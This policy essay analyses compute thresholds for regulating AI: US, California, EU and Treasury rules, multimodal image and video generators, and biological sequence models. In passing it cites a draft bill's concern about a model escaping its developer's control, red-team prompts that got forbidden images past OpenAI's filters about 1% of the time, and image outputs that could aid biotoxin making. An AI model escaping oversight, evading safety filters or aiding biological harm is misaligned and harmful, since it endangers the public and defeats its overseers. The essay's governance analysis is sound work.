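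Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for US law, would impose still heavier duties. A developer would have to test its models for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. It would publish a risk report at least every six months. With each release that was materially more capable or less protected, it would also publish a system card describing the model's abilities and tests. It would hire an independent evaluator, who would have access to its best models and be free to publish criticism. It would also protect its models against theft by insiders and outsiders, run regular penetration tests, and report serious incidents within 15 days.

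The choice between requiring notification and requiring a full programme of evaluation, reporting and security matters more for smaller training runs. Suppose, for illustration, that notification costs a developer $5,000 in staff time and the full programme costs $1 million. The programme would add about 10% to the cost of a $10.4 million training run at 10^25 FLOP. At 10^23 FLOP, where a run costs about $100,000 on Clark's assumptions, notification would add 5%, but the programme would cost ten times as much as training the model.

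Using the same figures, a threshold low enough to include Stable Diffusion would also cover 108 language models. Extending notification to them would cost $540,000, while extending the full programme would cost $108 million. A government might reasonably pay the smaller sum to learn about popular image generators, but would almost certainly refuse to pay the larger one. The premise that over-inclusion is costly is therefore true for heavy duties but rather weak for a simple notice.

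The regulator also has to spend time reading notices, and may overlook an important one among hundreds about ordinary language models. Kumar and Manning warn that the growing number of covered models could strain governments' ability to enforce their rules, and suggest lighter duties for less risky models or a narrower scope. The problem is smaller if staff can sort the notices by a few simple facts, such as what the model produces and how many people use it.

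California's legislature accepted that compliance can be a burden even at 10^26 operations. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a July 2025 amendment to SB 53 that added a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The final law raised the figure to $500 million. According to a later Assembly analysis, developers that meet only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, while those that also meet the revenue test must in addition write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers largely decide the content themselves, because the law requires them to disclose whether and how they manage such risks but doesn't prescribe a standard. This keeps the cost of compliance down but also makes the duty easier to satisfy with little effort.

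### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

In the United States, the argument over compliance costs became a dispute about one digit in the exponent of the compute threshold. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, states the same conditions and says that the rules should apply "only" to developers who meet them.

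The proposal became a draft bill in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that Politico obtained the confidential text in October and that an Anthropic spokesperson said it contained the June framework's proposals. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

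David Sacks answered on X on 17 October with a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm start-ups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post. Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei had called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes, Sacks argued that wealthy laboratories could absorb the expense more easily than smaller rivals, so a rule meant for safety could protect established companies from competition.

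Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more on small companies, but Anthropic's second condition would exempt most of the companies he seems to have in mind. A start-up that spent $10 million on one training run and earned $20 million from AI would have no obligations under the June framework. His objection is stronger when applied to the future, as the word "eventually" suggests. If the price of computation keeps halving every two years, a run of 10^25 FLOP that cost $10.4 million on Clark's assumptions will cost about $2.6 million four years later. Almost any company with $500 million in AI revenue could then afford one, so the compute threshold would exclude hardly anyone, and the revenue and spending test would decide who was covered.

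Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It already publishes system cards and risk reports, so its competitors would have to change more than it would. But the lower threshold it proposes would cover more of its own models, so the proposal is not a way to avoid regulation. According to McCandlish, most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so they fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

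According to the National Law Review, SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and only models trained with more than 10^26 operations qualify. Anthropic may be a frontier developer because of one larger model, yet not have to publish a report for a smaller Claude model that is better than anything its competitors sell. The law would not cover a company with no model above the threshold, however capable its models were.

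If McCandlish's statement is typical of other developers, the forecasts of how many models would reach 10^26 are probably too high. Kumar and Manning's median was 24 models by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI's was about 30. No count of actual models from late 2026 is available to test these forecasts, and one company's remark about "most" of its models is not a substitute. Sacks puts leading models at about 10^27, which would suggest that other developers have kept scaling, but the largest model in Epoch AI's series, Grok 4, used half that much compute.

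### A separate problem among language models

The US dispute is only about language models, so modality plays no part in it. The two sides disagree because language models with very different training compute can be equally capable. An old model may have taken more compute than a new one that outperforms it, so ranking them by compute puts them in the wrong order, as it does with Stable Diffusion and AFM-on-device.

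*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, which suggests how quickly such pairs appear. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 45 months before December 2026, which is time for five doublings, or a factor of 32. At that rate, a developer could now match GPT-4, which was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, using about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the EU's threshold, GPT-4 would be presumed to pose a systemic risk, but the equally capable new model would not. The nine-month figure is uncertain and may not have held for so long, but even at a much slower rate, ranking models by training compute would put many of them in the wrong order.

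Anthropic's framework acknowledges that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. It also recommends that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. Better algorithms lower the right threshold for language models, while growth in training compute puts more models above any fixed threshold and so creates pressure to raise it. Anthropic and Sacks are each responding to one of these trends.

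However their dispute is settled, standalone image models would fall below the threshold. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 adds 20 models from Epoch AI's series, all of which process language. The only standalone models that might also cross the lower threshold are video generators such as Sora and Veo 3, if Epoch AI's guesses about them are right. Stable Diffusion's training compute is less than a hundredth of that threshold. A separate threshold for image generators would not help a legislator decide whether 10^25 or 10^26 is the right figure for Claude.

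## Whether multimodal models remove the problem

Many leading image generators are no longer separate from language models, which may weaken the case against a single threshold. Google built Gemini 3 Pro Image, an image generator it released in November 2025, on its language model Gemini 3 Pro, so a threshold that covers Gemini 3 Pro may already cover one of the strongest image generators. If developers of video, speech and biology models also built them on large language models, a threshold for language models would cover the best model of every kind, and the standalone models below it would matter less each year. This objection largely holds for Google's image generators, but it is much weaker for music, some video generators, and the downloadable image models that people use to make sexual deepfakes.

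### Image generation inside language models

Google changed its approach to image generation within about a year. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a latent diffusion model, the same broad type as Stable Diffusion. Six months later, Google released Gemini 3 Pro Image, which also accepts documents and pictures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) calls it the company's most advanced image generator. A smaller model, released in June 2026, is built on the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and can answer with text as well as pictures, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026).

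Video models have started to change in the same way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) describes a single transformer that generates video and was trained on audio, video, images and text.

OpenAI's image generators have also gained language abilities. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can reason about a request and search the web before producing a picture. Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* reports that the model behind it led every image category by 242 points on LM Arena, a site where users vote between two models' results. Under the site's scoring system, that lead means winning about 80% of comparisons with the runner-up. People were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products by November 2026, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

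These abilities bring new dangers, which supports the objection. OpenAI asked Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make biotoxins and other dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to potentially help, so OpenAI applied the safeguards it uses for models with high capability in biology.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes biology and cybersecurity tests adapted from those the company gives to language models. Testers told the model to draw its reasoning and final answer inside a picture, then graded only the answer. Neither of the two models tested reached OpenAI's "High" level in either field. Stable Diffusion could make a convincing face but not a readable page of instructions. A generator that can do both shares some of a language model's risks, and there is a good case for putting it under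 the same rules.

### Three ways to combine modalities

A developer can turn text, images, audio and video into tokens and train the same parameters on all of them in a single run. An early-fusion design feeds pieces of an image straight into the main network alongside the text, while a late-fusion design processes the image in a separate component first. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* compared the two designs, both trained from scratch, and found that they reached about the same loss for the same compute, with early fusion using fewer parameters and more training tokens. The compute total is 6ND, with D counting tokens of every kind, so a threshold treats the two designs alike. The total doesn't divide neatly into a text part and an image part, because what the model learns from text about bicycles also helps it draw them.

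The second design attaches a new component to an already trained language model. LLaVA, an open chatbot that answers questions about pictures, works this way. LLaVA (2024) gives the settings for one version, which joins the image-reading part of CLIP to the language model Vicuna 1.5. A small network called a connector converts CLIP's output into a form that Vicuna can use. The first stage of training changes only the connector, using 558,000 examples, and the second trains the whole model on another 790,000. The compute total could cover only these two short stages, or it could also include all the compute that went into CLIP and Vicuna.

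In the third design, separate models work together in one product. ChatGPT Images 2.5 offers two image models, Sunburst and Flare. A language model first checks each request and refuses any that break OpenAI's rules. Another model checks the image generator's inputs and outputs. Each of these models has its own compute total, and their sum would measure the product rather than any one model. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2* shows that developers can also use an earlier image model under its own name, without going through ChatGPT.

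Outsiders can find it hard to tell which design a company has used. OpenAI describes the training data for Sunburst and Flare but does not identify any model they were built on. They may be standalone image generators or contain most of a large language model, and the compute total for each could differ a hundredfold depending on which is true.

### One model, two compute totals

The LLaVA settings are detailed enough to calculate both totals. CLIP's image reader divides each tile of 336 × 336 pixels into 576 tokens, and a large picture takes several tiles. The model has 7.06 billion parameters, and the second stage uses 790,000 examples. At an assumed 3,000 tokens per example, or a little over five tiles, that stage takes 6 × (7.06 × 10^9) × 790,000 × 3,000, or 1.0 × 10^20 FLOP. The first stage needs only about four operations per parameter for each token, because the language model's parameters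 stay fixed and training skips the calculation of how to change them. That adds 4.7 × 10^19 FLOP, for a total of about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

Vicuna 1.5 is a version of Meta's Llama 2 adapted for conversation. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and that of CLIP at 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP. Including both raises the total to 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is more than 600 times the compute LLaVA's developers added but still just below 10^23.

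The next table does the same with two larger language models. SPHINX, from Shanghai AI Lab and two universities, is built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The last row is hypothetical and applies LLaVA's two stages to Llama 3.1 405B.

| Model | Compute added to the existing parts (FLOP) | Total with the existing parts (FLOP) | Thresholds crossed by the addition alone | Thresholds crossed by the total |
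|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA settings, 7 billion parameters | 1.5 × 10^20 | 9.4 × 10^22 | None | None |
| SPHINX, 13 billion parameters | 3.0 × 10^22 | 1.9 × 10^23 | None | 10^23 |
| LLaVA's stages on Llama 3.1 405B | 8.5 × 10^21 | 3.8 × 10^25 | None | 10^23 and 10^25 |

Both thresholds in the table appear in the EU's rules and in the US Treasury's. Epoch AI's data lists SPHINX at 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP. That figure cannot include the training of its language model, Llama 2, because even the smaller version took nearly three times that much. Meta trained both sizes on 2 trillion tokens, so the 13-billion-parameter version took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

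Epoch AI's policy is to include the compute used to train ready-made components, but not all of the entries do. The original LLaVA, from April 2023, is listed at 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is exactly what 6ND gives for its underlying language model, the first LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. VILA1.5-13B, a similar model from Nvidia and MIT, is listed at only 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/34 as much, although its language model derives from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Including Llama 2's training compute brings VILA to about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is twice LLaVA's figure and above 10^23.

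The choice also affects counts of models. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's three NVLM models and LLaVA-OV-72B at 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP each, the same as Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, because their developers built all four on that model. A regulator who counted models above 10^24 FLOP would therefore find five, although all five share one large training run.

### How the EU counts combined models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require developers to count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities toward the 10^25 threshold. A developer that merges existing models, averages their parameters or uses them as a starting point must include the compute used to train them. The hypothetical image-reading version of Llama 3.1 405B would therefore be far above the threshold, even though the new training would account for only about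 0.02% of the total compute.

Compute used to generate private training data also counts, even if the developer discards some of the data. A company that generates 100 images and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. But if a small model is trained on a larger one's outputs, a method called distillation, the compute that trained the larger model does not count. A company could use a model above 10^25 FLOP to train a much smaller image generator this way and keep it below the threshold. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could report 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP for the LLaVA example when the true figure was slightly above 10^23.

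Who has to comply depends on who modified the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, when a company develops its own model further, the result is a later stage of the same model. On that reading, Gemini 3 Pro Image is a stage of Gemini 3 Pro, and any systemic-risk duties for the language model extend to the image generator. This is the best legal support for the objection, although the guidelines are not binding.

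A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If it cannot find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 1,500 times what the LLaVA stages would take. SPHINX's developers used 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP, also less than a third of the original 1.6 × 10^23 (about 5.2 × 10^22). The Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify. A small company could therefore give a large language model new image abilities without taking on these duties, and the original developer might never have tested for those abilities.

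Three questions about image components remain open. One is whether the original training of SPHINX's language model counts toward the lower threshold of 10^23. For that threshold, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". The original training updated parameters that are now in SPHINX, so it probably counts, but the explicit rule on reused models applies to the cumulative total for the 10^25 test.

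It is also unclear where one model ends and another begins. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* describes Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image as a transformer based on Gemini 3 Flash combined with an undisclosed rendering model. If the two parts form one model, their training compute should be added together. If they are two models in one system, the renderer might be far below the threshold, and Google could sell it separately without the duties that apply to the larger model.

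The third uncertainty is whether a component's earlier training counts as part of the modification. Suppose a company has trained an image generator with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and attaches it to another developer's language model, which took 1.1 × 10^25. The generator's compute is more than a third of the language model's, which is 3.7 × 10^24. The company therefore becomes responsible for a systemic-risk model if the generator's training counts, but almost certainly does not if only the compute used to join the two models counts.

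### What developers still release separately

Google makes many kinds of model, so its lineup is a useful test of how far those kinds have merged. The table lists the latest entry of each kind in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, with the date Google published or last updated the card.

| Kind of model | In the Gemini family | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Nano Banana 2.1, October 2026 | Imagen 4, May 2025 |
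| Video | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, November 2026 | Veo 3.1 Lite, April 2026 |
| Speech | Gemini 3.8 Audio, September 2026 | None listed |
| Music | None listed | Lyria 3.5, July 2026 |
| Biology | None listed | None listed |

Google's Gemini family now includes image and speech generation but not music, while Google offers video generation both within Gemini and as a separate model. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page still lists Veo (video), Lyria (music) and Genie (interactive worlds) as "specialized models". Separate video and music models were therefore still appearing in 2026, though these entries don't show how many people used them.

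The table also offers little evidence about biology, where the objection is weakest in principle. A protein model such as xTrimoPGLM has its own parameters and training run. A chatbot's training compute does not count toward whether that model crosses a threshold, even if the chatbot can discuss proteins. Their compute would be added together only if a developer trained the two models together or built one on the other.

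For images, the most important standalone models are the ones people can download. People can still use Stable Diffusion and the tens of thousands of variants that Hawkins and colleagues found, even though Google has moved to Gemini. The undressing websites that were still open in December 2026 probably rely on downloadable models, since the large companies try to block such requests. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to break its rules, about 1% of attempts with Sunburst produced a forbidden image that the user would have seen.

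Even a generator built on a language model may fall below 10^25 FLOP, because its total includes the compute of the model it was built on, which may not be its developer's largest. Epoch AI's estimates for Google's first Gemini models differ by a factor of 28, from 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 5.0 × 10^25 for Ultra. Google has not published the training compute of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which, judging by its name, is probably one of the company's smaller models. Such generators are even less certain to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, since some leading language models seem to fall below it.

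Crossing the threshold does not guarantee useful protection against deepfakes either, as the Grok episode showed.

Merging has therefore reduced under-inclusion most for image generators, including some of the best available, that are built on very large language models. It has made little difference for downloadable image models, separate music and video generators, or biological models. It does not reduce over-inclusion. A regulator who lowered the EU's threshold to reach Stable Diffusion would still capture the same 108 language-processing models.

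## A separate threshold for each kind of model

A legislature could cover Stable Diffusion without covering those 108 language-processing models by setting a separate threshold for image generators, for example 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and leaving the general one at 10^25. The United States has tried this in one field, biology, where Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general one, for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Few models crossed it, so it burdened few developers. But there is little evidence that those models were more dangerous than smaller ones, and a developer could avoid the threshold by adding enough text to the training data.

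### Two tests for a separate threshold

Heim and Koessler suggest two tests for a compute threshold in a specialised field. The first is whether scaling laws apply there, because the threshold makes sense only if models trained with more compute pose more risk. The second is how many developers could afford enough compute to cross it. Heim and Koessler think the threshold may be impractical if a great many could.

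A separate threshold for image generators still needs the test of risk. It removes the need to rank Stable Diffusion against Apple's language model AFM-on-device, but it works only if the more dangerous image generators take more compute to train than the less dangerous ones.

Image generators do poorly on both tests. A generator of modest quality is enough to make a sexual deepfake, so extra compute adds little to that danger. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, 5 × 10^22 FLOP costs about $35,000, which many companies and universities could afford. Video generators are better candidates for a threshold. A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000 at the same price. It is also plausible, though still a guess, that extra compute adds more to the danger, because a fake recording of a head of state has to be good enough to fool people who will examine it closely.

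Hooker objects that officials would have to choose the right threshold for every modality and keep each one up to date, and that governments already have too few technical staff to do this well for even one modality.

### The biology threshold and its record

The order's biology threshold was to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce issued an official definition. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a 2024 review, covered nearly a hundred models and identified one above 10^23 FLOP. This was xTrimoPGLM, a protein model with 100 billion parameters. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained it on 1 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the threshold. They used 768 A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. At full rated speed, those chips would have performed 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the estimate implies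 that they ran at about 18% of that speed, which is slow but possible.

More than a dozen other models were below the threshold but within a factor of ten of it. Hooker says that several models had already passed it without clearly posing more risk than earlier ones, and concludes that it may have been too low. But the review she cites lists only one model above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM, which had passed 10^23 before President Biden signed the order in October 2023. Its developers were in China, so a duty to report to the US government probably had no effect on them. The threshold may therefore not have covered any American biological model when it was new.

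Larger models followed, though more slowly than the review suggested. It found that the compute used to train biological models had grown 8- to 10-fold a year over six years. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) extended the data to more than 360 models and found rapid growth from 2017 to 2021, then a slowdown. If the largest model's compute had kept growing from mid-2023 at 8.7-fold a year, the low end of the review's range, it would have reached about 4 × 10^26 FLOP by mid-2026. The largest model in the table below was trained with less than a hundredth of that.

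| Model | Year | Parameters | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM | 2023 | 100 billion | 1 trillion protein tokens | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3 | 2024 | 98 billion | Proteins | Almost certainly above 10^23 | More than 1 |
| Evo 2 | 2025 | 40 billion | 9 trillion DNA letters | About 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |
| EDEN | 2026 | 28 billion | 9.7 trillion DNA letters | About 1.6 × 10^24 | 16 |

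The figures for Evo 2 and EDEN come from 6ND, counting each DNA letter as one token. Evo 2 relies partly on convolutions, so 6ND gives only a rough estimate of its training compute. It was trained on genomes from all forms of life, and Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes the model as the largest fully open biological model at its release in February 2025. According to NVIDIA, the largest version was trained on 2,048 H100 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, these chips would have needed about a month to perform the estimated 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

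EDEN is a family of models from the company Basecamp Research, trained on DNA from environmental samples containing many species. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* gives the size of its largest model and of its training data. *Computational Protein Science in the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) gives the number of parameters in ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale. A model of that size passes 10^23 FLOP after training on 170 billion tokens, about a sixth as many as xTrimoPGLM's developers used.

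The Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI set a higher biology threshold than the order did. The final rule (Federal Register, 2024) forbids deals involving models trained with more than 10^24 operations if developers trained them primarily on biological sequences, and more than 10^25 otherwise. Its biology threshold is a tenth of its general one, whereas the order's was a thousandth (10^23 compared with 10^26). Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. Dividing each general threshold by 100 would give biology thresholds of 10^24 for the order and 10^23 for the Treasury, the reverse of the actual figures.

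The Treasury says it weighed expert advice, the order's figures, likely growth in compute, and the number and origin of existing models at each level. It says its thresholds for forbidden deals cover some biological models from countries of concern, but it names none, and Epoch AI estimates that xTrimoPGLM's training compute was below 10^24. The Treasury may have known of other models, or xTrimoPGLM's total may have risen later, because its developers said in July 2023 that they were still training it. One commenter on the draft rule wanted investors to report deals involving biological models rather than be forbidden from making them, arguing that the relationship between training compute and biological risk was inconclusive.

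President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left the Treasury's threshold as the only one for biology models among the rules described so far. It restricts investors but does not require American laboratories to test or report their own models. The 10^26 threshold in California and New York is about 45 times Evo 2's training compute.

The Treasury's figure may also change. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) explains that an act of December 2025 wrote the investment programme into statute and called for changes to its scope, for which the Treasury must issue new regulations by March 2027. The act's provisions are to run for seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*.

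Without a legal duty, few developers of biological models report taking precautions. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) covers 1,196 models released since about September 2024, including some large language models. Only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment. Of the leading language models, 95% had safeguards against misuse, compared with only 1.4% of the others. The exceptions include some of the largest biological models. Evo 2's developers assessed its risks before release and removed certain sequences of viruses and other pathogens from its training data. ESM3's developers also removed such sequences from the training data for its downloadable version. A threshold of 10^23 would therefore have covered some developers who were already taking precautions and missed most of those who were not.

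### Does risk rise with compute in biology?

Larger protein models predict protein sequences better. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that their loss closely follows a power law in several studies, and that they still seem undertrained with amounts of data that would be more than enough for language models. xTrimoPGLM also beat ESM2-15B, a smaller protein model from Meta, on most tests. Basecamp Research (2026) says that training EDEN revealed new scaling laws, with abilities jumping as biological datasets grew "larger and richer". This claim comes from the company's announcement of a new product, and it attributes the gains to data, which compute measures only indirectly.

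A model that predicts sequences better is not necessarily more useful or more dangerous. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) notes that scaling laws for biological data remain largely unstudied. It cites a meta-analysis in which performance improved predictably with scale on only 39% of 46 practical tasks. On the others, performance rose and fell, got worse or showed no trend. The meta-analysis covered language models, where scaling is best understood, so there is little reason to expect scaling to be more predictable in biology.

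Compute is also a poor way to rank protein models because their developers have not used it efficiently. *Computational Protein Science in the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* reports that the studies of this efficiency all found a poor balance between model size and training data in existing models. Two protein models with equal training compute may therefore differ considerably in ability, and a developer could build a better model by improving the balance while staying below the threshold.

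In its 2026 review, Epoch AI concludes that progress in biological AI seems to depend more on data availability and quality than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. Heim and Koessler likewise think data quality matters much more for specialised tools, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, than for general-purpose models. They are more open to a threshold for large sequence models such as ESM3, although they find the research on scaling those models equally limited.

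Differences in training data could even make a smaller model more capable than a larger one at some tasks. Evo 2 is the largest model in the table, but its developers removed certain viral sequences from its training data, so it may be worse at tasks involving those viruses than a much smaller model trained on them. Training a small model on viral proteins would take little compute. The protein database UniProtKB had 252 million entries when Epoch AI reviewed it in 2024, and about 2% were viral. At an average of 200 amino acids each, that is about 1 billion tokens. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on all of them ten times would take 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the order's threshold. Such a model may or may not be dangerous, and its training compute would not indicate which.

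In biology, training compute therefore does not track the risk from specialised tools. Whether it does for large sequence models is still unknown. More compute makes these models better at their training task and may make them more dangerous, but studies so far have measured only the improvement at the training task.

### How many developers would it cover?

Crossing 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's rental price. Epoch AI's 2026 review gives a much higher cost, in the high millions of dollars for 10^24 FLOP, but that would still put a 10^23 run below $1 million. Hundreds of universities and companies could afford either sum. This is why Heim and Koessler doubt that a threshold for biological tools would be practical, and cheaper chips add to the reason for doubt.

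Probably only a small fraction of the 1,196 biological models have used more than 10^23 FLOP in training. An exact count is impossible because Epoch AI has compute estimates for only a small subset of them, but most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and a model with 1 billion would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23. The largest biological models took about a hundredth of the compute of leading general-purpose ones, and typical ones took far less.

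The number of models over the threshold could rise quickly if the law treated adapted models as new ones. Of the 1,196 models, 253 are fine-tuned versions of earlier models, and 58 of those derive from Meta's ESM-2 family. Anyone can download Evo 2 and adapt it to a narrow task at little cost. If a regulator counted the original training, as the EU does for general-purpose models, every adapted version of Evo 2 would be more than 20 times over the threshold. A rule that applied mainly to large developers in 2025 could soon apply to a doctoral student with a few chips, unless it exempted small modifications.

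Universities produce the vast majority of documented biological models, so a lower threshold would mainly affect academics. A threshold of 10^22 would have covered the dozen or more models that Epoch AI found close to the order's figure in 2024, several of them from university groups. It would still have missed the small virus model, which used less than a hundredth of that compute. For now, a threshold of 10^23 passes the test of numbers for biology, but any threshold low enough to cover the specialised tools would fail it.

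### What counts as a biological model?

A separate threshold also needs a rule for deciding which models it applies to. The order based its rule on the training data. Its lower figure applied to a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data", and most readers take "primarily" to mean more than half.

Meta's Galactica shows the difficulty. It took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, and its data included UniProt, a collection of proteins, and RefSeq, which links DNA, RNA and protein sequences. But most of the data was scientific text, so Epoch AI concluded that the lower threshold probably did not apply. Galactica would then have fallen under the general threshold of 10^26, even though it could work with biological sequences. Epoch AI and Hooker also mention Llama-molinst-protein-7b, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on instructions about proteins. It is a weaker example because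 it would probably have been below 10^23 FLOP even if it had counted as biological. If LLaMA-7B was trained on about 1 trillion tokens, like the 13-billion-parameter version, its training took roughly 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

A language model could fall into this gap even if its training data included every protein sequence that scientists have collected. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the main public databases held about 7 billion sequences. At 200 amino acids each and one token per amino acid, they come to 1.4 trillion tokens. A language model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from about 10 trillion tokens, so these sequences would make up only 14% of its training data. The model would have trained on more protein data than xTrimoPGLM, but the order would not have required its developer to report anything.

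A developer could also exploit the definition, as Hooker points out, by keeping biological data below 50%. Adding slightly more than 1 trillion tokens of ordinary text to xTrimoPGLM's training data would have doubled its training compute to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, at an extra cost of about $420,000. It would also have raised the applicable threshold from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP. The text might have made the model somewhat worse at proteins, since the same parameters would have had to handle both. The Treasury's definition has the same weakness, but its two thresholds are only a factor of ten apart, so a developer has less to gain.

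Even an honest developer might not know whether its training data is mostly biological, because the order's definition does not specify the unit for measuring the share. For example, a dataset with 100 billion amino acids and 200 billion characters of English is one-third biological by characters. But a typical language model represents about four characters of English with one token, so the English comes to only 50 billion tokens. If each amino acid is one token, the dataset is two-thirds biological by tokens.

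A regulator could stop dilution by counting only the compute spent on biological tokens. The language model with 14% protein data would then have 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP of biological training, well above the threshold of 10^23, and adding text would not reduce that figure. But a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would also reach the threshold if just 1% of its tokens were biological. The rule could therefore cover many ordinary language models whose developers had included some biological sequences in their scientific data, and the regulator would have to test them to find out whether 1% was enough to matter.

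A threshold for image generators would have a similar problem. Google trained Gemini 3 Pro Image on top of a language model, so the image generator might well count as a text model under a definition based on the majority of its training data.

### A percentile within each group

Hooker proposes examining the top 5% to 10% of models each year, which would replace fixed thresholds with a ranking. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60% of median income and so changes with incomes. Regulators could rank each group of models separately, for example general-purpose models and biological ones. They would not need to decide how much compute makes a protein model dangerous, and a steady supply of models to examine would help new government institutes build expertise. Hooker wants the ranking to use an index of several measures, but compute alone is enough to show how the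 method behaves.

Epoch AI's vision series has 18 models from 2021 and 2022, or about nine a year. Both 10% and 5% of nine are less than one model, so the regulator would have to round up and take the largest model each year. Ten percent of the 58 language models from those two years is about six.

Developers would not learn each year's cutoff until the year was over. The regulator could avoid this by announcing the cutoff in advance, based on the model it had selected the year before. The table applies that version to the vision series, with the corrected figure for ViT-22B and without LLaVA-OV-72B.

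| Year | Largest vision or video model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cutoff from the year before | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Noisy Student | 2.6 × 10^22 | 8.7 × 10^21 | Yes |
| 2020 | ViT-Huge/14 | 4.3 × 10^21 | 2.6 × 10^22 | No |
| 2021 | ViT-G/14 | 5.8 × 10^22 | 4.3 × 10^21 | Yes |
| 2022 | CoCa | 7.3 × 10^22 | 5.8 × 10^22 | Yes |
| 2023 | ViT-22B | 3.8 × 10^23 | 7.3 × 10^22 | Yes |
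| 2024 | Movie Gen Video | 1.6 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^23 | Yes |

The cutoff is unstable because it depends on a single model. In 2020 it would have covered nothing. For 2021 it would have dropped to a sixth of its previous level, although vision models had not become any more dangerous. That is only slightly above the 2021–2022 median of 2.9 × 10^21, so the cutoff would probably have covered far more than a tenth of the models from 2021. A percentile would be more stable in larger groups.

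The ranking also selects the wrong models for most of the purposes discussed earlier. Five of the six in the table analyse images and have no record of misuse. The sixth generates video and stands out partly because video takes more compute than still images. Splitting the group into classifiers, image generators and video generators would make the comparison fairer, but each group would be even smaller.

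A percentile threshold selects the same share of models whether all of them are harmless or most are dangerous. Hooker could answer that selecting a model for examination doesn't mean judging it dangerous, and that regulators learn something from examining a field's leading models whether or not they turn out to be risky. That is reasonable if the examination demands little of the developer. But it would be hard to justify imposing the EU's full systemic-risk duties on ViT-Huge/14 just because it was the largest vision model of a slow year.

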